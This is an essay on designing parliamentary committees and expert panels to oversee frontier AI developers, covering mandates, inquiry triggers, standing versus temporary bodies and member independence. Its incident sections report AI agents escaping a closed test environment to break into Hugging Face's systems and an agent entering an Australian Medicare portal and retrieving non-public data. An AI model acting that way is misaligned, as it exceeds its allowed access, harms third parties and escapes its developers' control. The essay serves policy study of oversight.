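# Designing expert review bodies to oversee frontier AI developers

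## What review bodies are and what they would review

A review body is a committee or panel that investigates a subject, publishes its findings and recommends what others should do. It does not license, fine or prohibit anything itself. The most familiar kind is the parliamentary select committee, a group of legislators from several parties whom a parliament appoints to take evidence on a subject and report. Panels of outside experts can do the same work. In 2026, committees in Britain and Australia began examining frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

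One of these committees, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, began an inquiry into AI adoption, safety and governance on 13 October 2026, having chosen the subject itself. Its announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), lists the tools it plans to use: evidence sessions, correspondence, visits and focused reports. The committee will then track its recommendations and return to unanswered questions. A review body's whole job is to choose subjects, take evidence, make visits, report and follow up, and anything further requires someone else to act. The committee cannot itself pause high-risk training or prohibit deployment, so in a later report, *Guardrails for Growth*, it urged ministers to create a regulator that could do both, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee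 calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

### Regulators, evaluators, auditors and company boards

A regulator is a public authority with legal power to set requirements and enforce them. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office, for example, enforces data protection law and can demand information from companies and fine them. Its authority over frontier AI is narrow, however. *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, published by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights in September 2026, points out that British regulators have no power to test AI systems before release or to stop a release. The Information Commissioner's Office had told the committee that the problems were not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, but it was speaking only of privacy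 and data protection. On 10 November 2026, Australia's government proposed an AI safety regulator, which would have a wider remit, but the proposal still has to pass through the legislative process, as the law firm Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) notes.

An evaluator tests AI models or a developer's safeguards. The best-known public evaluator is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the Cabinet Office. AISI tests leading models before and after their release, shares its findings with officials in Britain and allied countries, and funds and conducts research on making models safer. In mid-2026, AISI said it had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding.

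AISI has no statutory power. Developers give it access to their models under voluntary agreements, and can decline. In a September 2026 letter, AISI reported that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the company's Mythos 5.1 model. Britain's AI minister later announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not name them all, according to the Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. AISI planned from the start to publish only selected results and to withhold proprietary and security-sensitive material, as the trade association techUK (2024) explained. It also does not tell governments what to do. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* was not meant to make policy recommendations, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural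 report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. A select committee, by contrast, exists to make recommendations and relies mostly on other people's measurements.

A paid auditor checks a company's claims, and the company usually pays the fee. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a full version in which outsiders with deep access to non-public information would verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. The paper presents this as a goal and says the more demanding forms are not yet feasible. In the nearest current example, OpenAI (2026) brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, after the July breach described below to validate its understanding of what its models had done. They checked one incident, which is much less than an audit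 of the firm.

Finally, a developer can have its own safety board. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which consists of company directors, has had the authority since September 2024 to delay a model's release until the company addresses safety concerns.

| Kind of body | Current example | What it can see | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review body | Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee | Testimony, submissions, letters, published material, whatever a developer shows its visitors | Witnesses and papers, in practice only within the country; no change in a developer's conduct |
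| Regulator | Information Commissioner's Office | What it demands under data protection law | Compliance with that law, through orders and fines; no delay of a release on general safety grounds |
| Evaluator | AISI | Models that developers agree to share, often before release | Nothing |
| Paid auditor | CrowdStrike, for OpenAI | What the client opens to it | Nothing beyond its contract |
| Company safety board | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | In principle, anything the company holds | Delay of the company's own releases |

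Access tends to be best where independence is worst. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies*, studied nine auditing regimes in fields such as aviation, nuclear cybersecurity and finance, and graded four types of auditor on independence, resources, competence and access. Internal auditors have ready access and serve private interests. Auditors whom the company selects have a reason to be lenient, since they want the company to select them again. Public bodies come out as the most independent, with inflexible resources. These are idealised grades from the literature on auditing; the researchers did not measure how well any regime worked, and parliamentary committees are not among their types. Still, it seems fair to extend the pattern. A select committee can say what it likes about a developer, and most of what it would like to talk about is out of its sight. (Embedded assessment,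 in which outside experts work inside a developer with access close to that of its staff, is an attempt to get independence and access together.)

### What a developer knows that outsiders do not

Two incidents in 2026 illustrate the gap. In July, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped the closed environment in which OpenAI was testing their hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models had done it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. In the other incident, on 18 June, American time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health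 insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented this by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public, and the agency's staff found the message the next day. The Prime Minister's office was told nine days after the email. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives this chronology, and Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) carried the officials' public account on 24 September. OpenAI's own review found no evidence that the agent had reached patient-level records.

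The current inquiries had other causes besides these incidents. Australia's parliament appointed its Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August (Baker McKenzie, *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy*, 2026), when nobody in the Australian government knew about the portal. The Commons committee said it was prompted by whistleblower testimony, resignations and warnings from security officials. The incidents gave committees specific events to ask about. In the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked the AI minister what reporting requirements covered an event like the Hugging Face breach and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient.

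A developer is the first to know about more than incidents. It knows which models it is training, how it trains them and how it divides its computing power among them. Brundage and colleagues count all of this among the non-public information that an auditor would need. The developer also knows how it uses models that it has not released. The main driver of the Hugging Face breach was an internal-only research model, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), so testing OpenAI's public products would not have covered that model.

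Developers publish many of their test results, but Brundage and colleagues object that readers can seldom judge from these exactly how the company ran a test, whether the conclusion generalises, or whether somebody softened or withheld a bad result. When outsiders are given access, the developer can substantially influence when they test, what they test and what they publish. Developers also base release decisions on unpublished test information. They assured the Commons committee that they would not release unsafe models, but according to the Society for Computers & Law, the evidence showed that each company applies its own threshold and judges for itself whether it has met it.

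There is a case for some of this secrecy. A detailed account of how a model might help somebody make a chemical weapon is itself dangerous, and companies have ordinary trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues accept this, and it is a large part of why they argue that publication alone is not enough and that some trusted outsider has to see the confidential material. This is awkward for a review body, whose main product is a public report, because it can publish less of its evidence when that evidence is more sensitive.

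The company may not know either. OpenAI missed, or failed to act on, several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments before they reached Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which cites the company's own technical report. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), by the programmer Simon Willison, draws on a talk by OpenAI and reports that the company learned it was behind the attack when it asked for its credentials to be revoked and found that they already had been. The Medicare access turned up in a retrospective search through billions of agent runs. Information Age reported from the Australian hearing that by October OpenAI had about 50 petabytes of data to review and had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents. At the hearing, the company's chief strategy officer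 agreed that the Medicare breach might not have come to light without OpenAI's own email. A committee that questions witnesses can learn only what the developer's staff know, which differs from what its logs contain.

### How an inquiry runs

A select committee inquiry follows a fairly standard course, as a completed Australian one shows. On 26 March 2024 the Senate passed a resolution creating the Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence. The resolution included terms of reference, which define what an inquiry covers, and these were broad enough to take in the opportunities and impacts for Australia of the uptake of AI. The committee then invited written submissions from anyone and, according to its *Terms of Reference* page, held hearings in Canberra and Sydney on 20 and 21 May. It published an interim report in October 2024 and a final report in November. The last stage is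 the government response, in which ministers formally state which recommendations they accept. The Australian Government (2026) tabled its response on 1 April 2026, having taken about twice as long to reply as the committee's eight-month inquiry.

Inquiries in Westminster run a similar course, except that many committees there are permanent, so their members can decide to open an inquiry without a resolution of the House. Most permanent committees in the Commons scrutinise a government department. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023) describes the committee's task as examining its department's spending, administration and policy, and checking that government decisions rest on sound scientific evidence. That description does not mention AI companies. The committee can question them, but its formal purpose in doing so is to judge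 what the government is doing about them.

Ministers often give evidence last, so that members can question them about what the other witnesses said. On 8 July 2026, for example, three ministers made up the final panel of a Commons inquiry into AI and the workforce (Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). The British government has about two months to reply to a committee's report. The Joint Committee on Human Rights published its report on 14 September 2026, and *AI & Human Rights*, by the lawyers Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), gives 14 November as the date for the reply. Only the government has to reply, so a developer can ignore a recommendation about it without breaching any rule of parliament.

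Committees also depart from this sequence when they are in a hurry. Australia's joint committee sent its early advice to the Prime Minister in a letter on 12 October 2026, less than eight weeks after its appointment. The government announced mandatory safety requirements for frontier developers on 10 November, before the committee published its final report with 46 recommendations. The new Commons inquiry has no closing date. Its members plan to issue separate calls for evidence on narrow questions and to keep the inquiry open while individual pieces of work finish.

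### What would count as good oversight

Stein and colleagues call an audit effective if it assesses the relevant benefits and harms accurately, at little cost and without much delay. A review body also needs to be accurate and fast. But unlike an auditor, it picks its own subjects, so it can do careful work on the wrong one, and nobody has to act on its findings, so even accurate and timely reports can have no effect. The quality of its oversight therefore depends on whether it picks the right subjects, reaches true findings, reports them in time and gets people to act on them.

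A body has the right subjects if it looks into what matters most, given what its members could have known. On 8 July 2026 the Commons committee was asking ministers about jobs, which was a good subject. Eight days later Hugging Face announced the attack, and containment of AI agents looked more urgent. A body should not fail the test because of that kind of bad luck, but it should fail for avoiding a subject because it is awkward for somebody.

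True findings hold up when documents, logs or later disclosures appear. Honest witnesses alone do not ensure this. If a committee had asked OpenAI in July 2026 whether its agents had entered any Australian government system, the company could have answered no in good faith, and the committee would have published a false finding.

A report is timely if it reaches decision-makers before they decide and while its findings are still accurate. The second condition is hard to meet in this field. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Findings about how a company governs itself should last longer.

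Consequences are changes in what governments or developers do because of the body's work, and it is hard to show that the work caused them. The Australian government described its November measures as aligned with the joint committee's early advice. The committee may have persuaded ministers, or ministers may have made up their minds once the Medicare breach was in the headlines.

Three features of a body's design plausibly affect all four parts. Political detachment is how far members can choose topics and reach findings without regard to party, government or re-election. Resources are staff, money and expertise. Time horizon is how far ahead a body looks and how long its members and mandate last. The existing committees' time horizons differ widely. Australia's joint committee went from appointment to final report in little more than three months. The Irish parliament's AI committee has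 24 months, according to Mondaq's *Oireachtas Joint Committee On Artificial Intelligence Publishes 85 Recommendations*.

Independence, expertise and a long mandate each have drawbacks. Members with no ties to party or government may reach franker findings, but unlike legislators, they cannot vote for the bills they recommend. Technical experts often come from the developers (AISI's chief technology officer used to lead the governance team at OpenAI), so a body that recruits more of them may have to watch its independence more closely. A long mandate gives members time to learn the subject, but the models they study may be out of use by the time they finish. The Irish committee addresses this by publishing as it goes. Its first interim report, with 85 recommendations, drew on only seven public meetings.

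## Setting the mandate and deciding who can start an inquiry

Whether a review body examines the right subjects depends first on who chooses them. A permanent select committee in the House of Commons can open an inquiry into anything within its mandate (the written statement of what it exists to examine) if most of its members want one, without a minister's agreement. Permanent committees in the House of Lords, the unelected second chamber, have the same freedom. On other bodies, members often need permission to start an inquiry or have to wait for someone to request one.

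### Self-initiated and requested inquiries

The European Parliament comes close to the British arrangement. Under its rules (European Parliament, 2025), a committee needs authorisation from the Conference of Presidents to report on a subject that nobody has referred to it. The Conference consists of the Parliament's president and the leaders of its political groups. EU Monitor's *Own-initiative procedure (INI)* explains that in practice the Conference refuses only when a proposal fails the formal conditions, chiefly that the subject falls within the EU's powers. In theory, though, party leaders could use the requirement to block an awkward subject.

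Australian committees have less freedom to start inquiries. The general-purpose committees of the House of Representatives look into matters that the House or a minister refers to them, according to the Australian Parliament's *House standing committees*. However, departments' annual reports and the Auditor-General's reports go to the committees automatically, so members can start an inquiry from one of those without asking for a referral. A minister can refer a matter simply by writing a letter. On 12 January 2026, the home affairs minister wrote to the Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security to refer a draft bill on antisemitism, hate and extremism, according to that committee's terms of reference.

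Australia's 2026 AI committee needed a vote in both houses of parliament. *From patchwork to playbook* (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026), a briefing by the law firm Clayton Utz, reports that the opposition Coalition proposed the committee and the government agreed. The Liberal Party of Australia's *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* gives the same account. The government has a majority in the lower house, so it could have refused. Its agreement gave both main parties a stake in the result, which may partly explain why it took ministers less than a month to announce measures along the lines of the committee's early advice.

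Agreeing to start an inquiry does not settle who controls its work. Before the committee sent that advice, a senior adviser in the Prime Minister's office marked up a copy, making several suggestions and writing "fine" beside some passages, according to The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026). David Pocock, an independent senator, said the committee was serving a political purpose, but its two chairs insisted that it was working independently. The markings do not show that the committee changed anything in response.

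The advantage of starting an inquiry on request is that somebody is waiting for the answer. The US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until 1995, worked mainly on requests from committee chairs. The drawback is that people seldom ask for an inquiry into their own failures. The US Cyber Safety Review Board investigated major hacking incidents when the homeland security secretary convened it, so a member of the government chose the incidents, even though the government's own networks might be the subject. Similarly, a minister who has just praised a voluntary agreement with AI developers has little reason to ask whether they are keeping it.

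Self-initiated inquiries can cover subjects that a sponsor would not choose, but they may also produce a report that nobody wanted. They usually need the support of a majority of the committee, so in a parliament where the governing party has most of the seats on most committees, its members can block a subject without any formal veto. Germany's constitution addresses this problem for special committees of inquiry by requiring the Bundestag to set one up if a quarter of its members demand it. A review body for AI could adopt a more limited version of this rule by letting a minority of members force a hearing.

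### Mandates that reach companies only through a ministry

A committee that can choose its own inquiries is still limited to subjects within its mandate. Most permanent Commons committees cover the work of one government department. The House of Commons' *Select committees related to government departments* (2022), the standing order that governs them, extends this remit to the department's associated public bodies.

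This mandate works well enough for things the government has done, and it plainly covers AISI's budget. It is harder to apply to how OpenAI supervises a research model used only internally, because no ministry spends money on that, administers it or (at least until recently) has had a policy about it. A committee can still examine the subject by asking whether the government should have had a policy, and chairs who want to question developers routinely do this. But the next chair may read the mandate more narrowly, or a reluctant company may argue that its internal affairs fall outside it.

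When a committee's mandate is tied to a department, its scope also changes when the government reorganises. AISI began in the science department and now sits in the Cabinet Office, so on a strict reading, the committee that knew most about AISI can no longer scrutinise it.

Australia's public accounts committee, which follows public spending, has the same limit. It returned to AI at a hearing in April 2026. For the session on emerging technologies, the programme carried by Medianet (2026) listed witnesses from the audit office, the tax office, the health and finance departments and two other public agencies, but no developers. That was sensible for a committee concerned with how the public service uses AI, but it means that a standing committee can hold regular hearings on AI without ever questioning the companies that make it.

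The wording of a temporary committee's mandate can have a similar effect. The Senate's 2024 Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence was asked to examine the "uptake" of AI, including harms such as bias, discrimination and error. The committee could discuss an unreleased model under recent trends, but its mandate did not require this, because a model that only its developer has used has had no uptake.

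Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights covers a theme rather than a government department, so it could examine AI outside government. In its September 2026 report, it complained that British law mostly applies when somebody deploys an AI system, which puts responsibility on users and leaves out the designers. Mandates tied to a single department have a similar bias, since departments buy and use AI but rarely build it.

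### A mandate that names developers

The following draft shows what a direct mandate might look like. The numbers in it are placeholders.

> 1. The committee examines how companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models train, test, secure and use them, including models they have not released. It also examines how public authorities oversee those companies.
> 2. Each year the committee publishes a list of the companies it considers covered, with reasons.
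> 3. The committee opens an inquiry by majority vote. One third of its members may require it to hold an evidence session on a subject within clause 1.
> 4. Within 30 days of a serious incident, a proposal for new rules on developers, or a written request from a regulator or AISI, the committee decides whether to open an inquiry. If it declines, it publishes its reasons.
> 5. Before opening an inquiry, the committee consults any other committee with an interest in the subject. No other committee may veto the inquiry.
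> 6. The committee reports directly to parliament. Ministers and companies may check a draft for factual errors and for information that would endanger security. The committee's conclusions are not subject to their approval.

Clause 1 sets most of the mandate's scope. The words "whether or not the companies have released them" include internal models like the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach, and the word "use" covers what a developer does with its own systems, such as having them write code or run experiments. The second sentence lets the body examine ministers and AISI too, because a body that looked only at companies would miss cases where a developer reported a problem and officials did nothing.

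The annual list replaces a technical definition of developers, such as one based on the computing power they use for training. Lawmakers often like that kind of definition because it is precise, but a fixed number goes out of date and parliaments amend mandates slowly. The drawback of a list is that members can leave off a company they would rather not offend, so the clause requires them to give reasons.

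Clause 4 lets others propose a subject for inquiry without letting them dictate the conclusions. It would not give the committee any more power over a company based abroad, because a mandate defines what members may look into and does not oblige anyone overseas to talk to them.

### Standing committees and committees for a single report

A temporary committee is easier to create because it needs only one political agreement. It can also recruit members who care about the subject, and its deadline forces it to finish. Fowler, a researcher at the Hansard Society, a charity that studies parliament, praised House of Lords committees for long-term, high-quality inquiries that cross departmental lines. But in *Contributing to the first full-scale review of Lords scrutiny committees* (Fowler, 2018), she wrote that outsiders could not easily tell why the House had chosen a temporary committee's topic,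 and that follow-up on these committees' work was weak.

Follow-up is weak because temporary committees dissolve after they report. The Lords' first committee on AI finished its work in 2018. The chamber's Liaison Committee, which supervises the other committees, later held a single evidence session on what had become of the AI committee's recommendations, according to the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Artificial Intelligence Committee* page. The Lords then set up another temporary committee, on AI in weapons. It published 36 conclusions and recommendations in December 2023, according to the UK Government's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee*, and then also dissolved. In Australia, by the time ministers responded to the Senate's 2024 committee, no committee remained to question them about their response.

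A standing committee keeps its files and contacts, and can ask the same question every year until it gets an answer. This matters because frontier developers change their practices so often that one inquiry gives only a snapshot. The main danger is that members and developers become too comfortable with each other. A committee that depends on a company's goodwill for its next visit may soften its next report, while a temporary committee has less reason to because it does not need to return. A standing body also has to find work in quiet periods, though this does not seem to be a problem in 2026.

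Two Australian committees favoured a standing body, but with quite different designs. In 2025 the public accounts committee called for a statutory Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies. Linda Burney, the accounts committee's chair, warned that the technology would soon outpace the government's ability to put a framework in place, according to the Australian Parliament's *Audit Committee recommends whole of government framework for AI use*. Under the Australian Parliament's *List of recommendations*, the new committee would automatically receive any bill on these technologies, review existing law for gaps in the protection of rights, and report every year on how the federal government uses AI. Legislative rules on AI, the rules for its use in the public service, and statutory appointments in the field would also need the committee's approval.

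With those approval powers, the committee would no longer be only a review body. The powers are attractive because ministers could not ignore a committee that can block their rules. But its members would share responsibility for every rule they approved, and when a rule failed, they would be investigating their own decision. The speed of rule-making would also depend on the committee's timetable. Automatic referral of bills seems the better part of the proposal, because it involves members early without either problem.

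The temporary committee that Parliament created in August 2026 asked for a permanent successor. Its October letter called for an ongoing parliamentary inquiry to monitor AI and rapidly review new regulation when required, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). The final report, out by 24 November according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*, repeated the call for a standing committee, as Piper Alderman notes. This proposal is more modest than the 2025 one. Rapid review suits a field in which ministers are writing rules quickly, though a committee that spends all its time on new rules will have little left to oversee the companies.

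A parliament can set up a standing committee by resolution, without an Act. Both houses of the Australian Parliament appointed the Joint Standing Committee on the National Disability Insurance Scheme this way, on successive days in July 2025 (*Committee Resolution*, 2025). A resolution is quick, but each new parliament has to pass it again, and a government with a majority can let it lapse by doing nothing. A sensible order would be to start with a resolution and legislate once the committee's work has shown which powers it needs.

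### Two expert bodies with rights of initiative

Two expert bodies outside parliaments have mandates that combine compulsory work with work their members choose. The older is the US Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the agency that licenses American reactors. The Commission appoints up to 15 members for four-year terms. The committee cannot grant or refuse a licence, but the Atomic Energy Act requires it to review every application to build or operate a commercial power reactor, and its report goes on the public record. It also advises on the hazards of existing reactors and whether proposed safety standards are adequate. The Commission's regulations allow it to review other safety questions on its own initiative.

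Congress wrote the committee into law after a dispute over an experimental reactor planned near Detroit. In 1956 the committee was only an internal adviser to the Atomic Energy Commission, the predecessor agency. It reported that it didn't have enough information to be confident the reactor would be safe. The agency kept the report confidential and issued the construction permit anyway. A year later, Congress made the committee's reviews compulsory and its reports public. The agency could still overrule the committee, but the public would be able to see that it had.

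When a review is compulsory, nobody can choose its subject, including people who would prefer that the committee looked elsewhere. Compulsory review also appears to survive political pressure better than discretionary review. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to cut the personnel and functions of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the minimum that the committee's statutory duties require. Those duties include licence reviews, but the committee's right to open other reviews is in the agency's regulations, so it is more exposed to such an order. Anyone drafting a mandate for an AI review body should put the right to open reviews in the Act itself.

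A reactor developer's licence application triggers a compulsory review, but frontier AI developers in most countries do not apply for licences, so their reviews would need a different trigger. Reviewing every model release would be the nearest equivalent, but the large developers release models every few months, and a small committee would have no time for other work. Serious incidents and major changes to a company's published safety policy are more manageable triggers.

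The other body is the scientific panel of independent experts under the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission selects its members, who must be independent of AI providers. They advise the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and Article 90 of the Act gives them the power to issue a "qualified alert". The panel can do this if it has reason to suspect one of two things: that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for classification as having "systemic risk", which brings extra duties for its provider. (The Act presumes that a model meets them if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.)

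Only the panel can issue an alert, though an individual member, a national parliament or a worried employee can try to persuade it to do so. An alert must include reasons, the relevant facts and a contact point at the provider, and it can draw on information the panel gathered on its own initiative. If the panel needs more information, it can ask the Commission to request it from the provider.

After an alert, the Commission may demand documents from the provider, evaluate the model (with access to its source code if necessary), and eventually require the provider to restrict or withdraw it. Article 90 does not oblige the Commission to use these powers, and it must inform the AI Board, which represents the member states, before it does. It is unclear whether the panel has ever raised an alert, and the article does not require anyone to publish one. If the Commission privately ignored an alert,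 outsiders could not tell that there had been one. Congress ended the same situation for reactors in 1957. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it is doubtful that an alert could have covered a purely internal research model.

Experts' freedom to choose a subject matters less if someone else controls the text. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, would let groups of experts publish special reports on timely topics as preliminary drafts, without waiting for governments. The panel's annual report, however, would go to a council of 40 states, which could change its wording by a two-thirds majority (27 votes if all 40 took part). They defend this as a way to win political support for the findings. That trade-off seems reasonable for a UN body but unsuitable for a body whose main job is to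 criticise.

### Overlap, headlines and gaps

Several committees often want to investigate the same popular subject. In *Setting Canada's AI Policy Priorities*, Geist (2026) described the industry committee he was addressing as one of several in both houses then working on AI. Webb and colleagues note that when Australia's joint committee started, a Senate inquiry into AI and data centres and a New South Wales inquiry into data centres were already under way, and South Australia had announced a royal commission on AI. Some duplication is useful, since two committees may reach different findings and the second can press a witness who was vague with the first. But no committee will get to the difficult questions if they all ask developers the same introductory ones.

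Committees have ways of managing overlapping remits. Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee, attended a February 2026 session that the Joint Committee on Human Rights held with the AI minister, according to the transcript (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). Attending another committee's session takes little effort and is probably underused. For laws that fall to more than three committees, the European Parliament's leaders can propose a temporary joint committee as a last resort (Mańko, 2024). The Lords went further and for decades kept away from the departmental work of the Commons. *Institutions Ignored* (Connolly, Flinders and colleagues, 2022) calls this a "self-denying ordinance". But such restraint can leave subjects unexamined, and in December 2020 a review of the Lords' committees recommended six new ones to close "scrutiny gaps".

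Headlines also distort the choice of inquiry. Geist told the Canadian committee that pressure to "do something" about AI was understandable but risky, and had already produced a haphazard set of proposals. A subject in the news can still merit an inquiry. The Medicare breach gave Australian members documents, dates and a company executive to question, and they would have been foolish to ignore it. Problems arise when a recent incident displaces a slower but more important inquiry, or when members want a hearing but have no plans for a report.

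Gaps are harder to see because nobody is there to complain about them. In Britain, business committees ask about adoption and jobs, and the human rights committee asks about the people whom AI affects. No committee is mainly concerned with what developers do with their unreleased models. Policy that crosses departments raises a similar difficulty. In December 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the Commons Liaison Committee that he would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The Liaison Committee is a group of committee chairs who question the Prime Minister on all subjects, so it has little time for any one of them. Fowler proposed a permanent Lords committee on foresight, which would have looked for such gaps.

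A body with a broad mandate may also give too little attention to frontier developers. Australia's joint committee had 13 areas to cover. Judging by the references in Piper Alderman, about half a dozen of its 46 recommendations concern the core safeguards for frontier developers, and eight concern copyright and training data. The committee followed its mandate, but a body meant to oversee developers should give more weight to those safeguards than to copyright and training data.

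### A test for choosing topics

Members can put five questions to any proposed subject before they vote on it.

1. If the worst plausible answer turned out to be true, how much harm would follow, and could anyone undo it?
2. Is another body already looking into it, with better access?
3. Could hearings, documents or visits change what a reasonable person believes about it?
4. Who could act on the findings, and when will they decide?
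5. Would members still choose it if the newspapers had never mentioned it, and if the answer might embarrass their own party?

A bad answer to the third or fourth question should usually rule out a subject, however serious, because the inquiry would produce no new information or have no effect. The fifth question is a check on the members themselves.

The way developers control models that they use only internally easily meets the standard for an inquiry. The possible harm is large, as the Hugging Face breach suggests, and few outsiders are examining the controls. Staff can describe them and produce the written policies, and ministers drafting safety rules could use the findings. Whether a particular model could help somebody make a chemical weapon is at least as serious, but AISI can test for that, unlike a committee, and the committee could publish little of what it heard. A better inquiry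 would examine whether AISI gets access to the models it needs, and soon enough to matter.

Parliament can act on copyright, and elected members are well placed to settle a dispute over who should be paid. But the Australian government was already consulting on copyright reform when the joint committee began, and a later law can largely correct problems with payment. Copyright therefore belongs with a committee on culture or industry, unless no such committee will take it.

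The test depends on guesses, so members who want a subject badly enough will find answers that favor it. Publishing a list of the subjects they rejected, with a one-sentence explanation for each, would make this harder. Other committees could also use the list to see which subjects are still available.

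## Choosing members who are independent of party, government and industry

Even a committee with a good mandate can go easy on the people it examines if its members depend on them. A legislator may need the party's backing at the next election, an appointed expert may want a minister to renew the appointment, and either may hope for a job or a grant from a developer. To address these pressures, the founding document can specify who appoints the members and the chair, how many members come from each party, how long they serve, who can remove them, who sees their drafts and which interests they must declare. Simply stating that "members shall be independent" does little.

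The table compares four bodies on the first five of these points. Two are Westminster committees and two are American expert boards, whose rules are given as they stood in January 2025. The Cyber Safety Review Board investigated major hacking incidents. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is an agency that checks whether counter-terrorism programmes respect privacy and civil liberties.

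| | Commons departmental committee | Lords committee | Cyber Safety Review Board | Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints members | MPs, voting within their own parties | The House, from a list that party whips largely settle | The homeland security secretary | The president, with the Senate's consent |
| Who picks the chair | All MPs, by secret ballot | The House, in the same way as members | The secretary | The president, with the Senate's consent |
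| Party balance | In proportion to seats in the Commons | Mixed, including peers who belong to no party | No rule | At most three of five from one party |
| Length of term | Until the next election | Usually three years | Set by the department | Six years |
| Who can remove members | The Commons | The Lords | The secretary | The president, on grounds the law does not specify |

Party balance is the easiest of these to fix in advance. *The Resolution of appointment for the Parliamentary Joint Committee on Human Rights*, from the Parliament of Australia, specifies which office-holders nominate the committee's 12 members. The government's whip and its Senate leader nominate six between them, and the leader of the Greens in the Senate nominates one. Government members hold half the seats, so they need at least one other vote to pass anything, unless the chair has a casting vote.

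Australia's two AI committees differed in party balance. According to the Parliament of Australia, the Senate's 2024 committee had a Greens deputy chair, David Shoebridge, and an independent member, David Pocock. The 2026 joint committee has a Labor chair and a Liberal deputy chair. *Stop the Stitch Up* (2026), a petition on the website of the campaign group GetUp, complained that the two main parties dominated the joint committee and that Kate Chaney was its only independent. Because the public had only 16 working days to make submissions, the petition argued that the parties had very likely already agreed on the findings.

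That is a guess based on a timetable. But a committee run by two parties that have both governed carries a risk, since neither gains much by asking how long the government has been protecting its data badly. This time the members raised the subject anyway, advising the government in their October letter to review the protections on its data immediately, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*.

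### Elected MPs and appointed peers

People who prefer appointed members often cite their political detachment. Westminster has both elected and appointed members. MPs have elected their committees since 2010. Before that, party whips (the managers who organise each party's votes) largely chose them. In the Lords, the whips still have that influence. During the chamber's 2018 review of its committees, Lord Williams of Elvel remarked that the whips determined who sat on them, possibly for ever (House of Lords Liaison Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2018).

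The Commons therefore has the more independent method of selection, but peers have more freedom once they are selected. They keep their seats for many years, never face voters and mostly have no ministerial career ahead of them, so a whip has little to offer them or threaten them with. An ambitious MP on the governing side has to consider their seat, voters and career before signing a report that embarrasses a minister.

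Defenders of the Lords' committees say that this freedom improves the work. Meg Russell, director of the Constitution Unit at University College London, argued in the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2018) that peers can take a longer view and address subjects, particularly ethical ones, that are "too hot to handle" for elected members. The Hansard Society's *Evidence to the House of Lords Liaison Committee* (2018) adds that peers have no constituents to look after, so they have time for detailed reading and less need to choose inquiries that will make headlines.

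They also have experience. Hannah White of the Institute for Government, a think tank, told the House of Lords Liaison Committee that ministers prepare harder when they expect questions from former chancellors and former heads of the Treasury. She also described how government departments coordinated their thinking on immigration simply because ministers knew they would have to give evidence to a Lords inquiry. Russell calls this the "power of anticipated reactions". If this effect is real, a review body can change what officials do before it publishes anything.

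Continuity is another advantage. After the general election of 8 June 2017, the Lords chose its European Union committee on 27 June, and it was at work in early July. The Hansard Society points out that the equivalent Commons committee first met on 1 November. A delay of nearly five months would hamper a body overseeing frontier AI, because developers release models so often.

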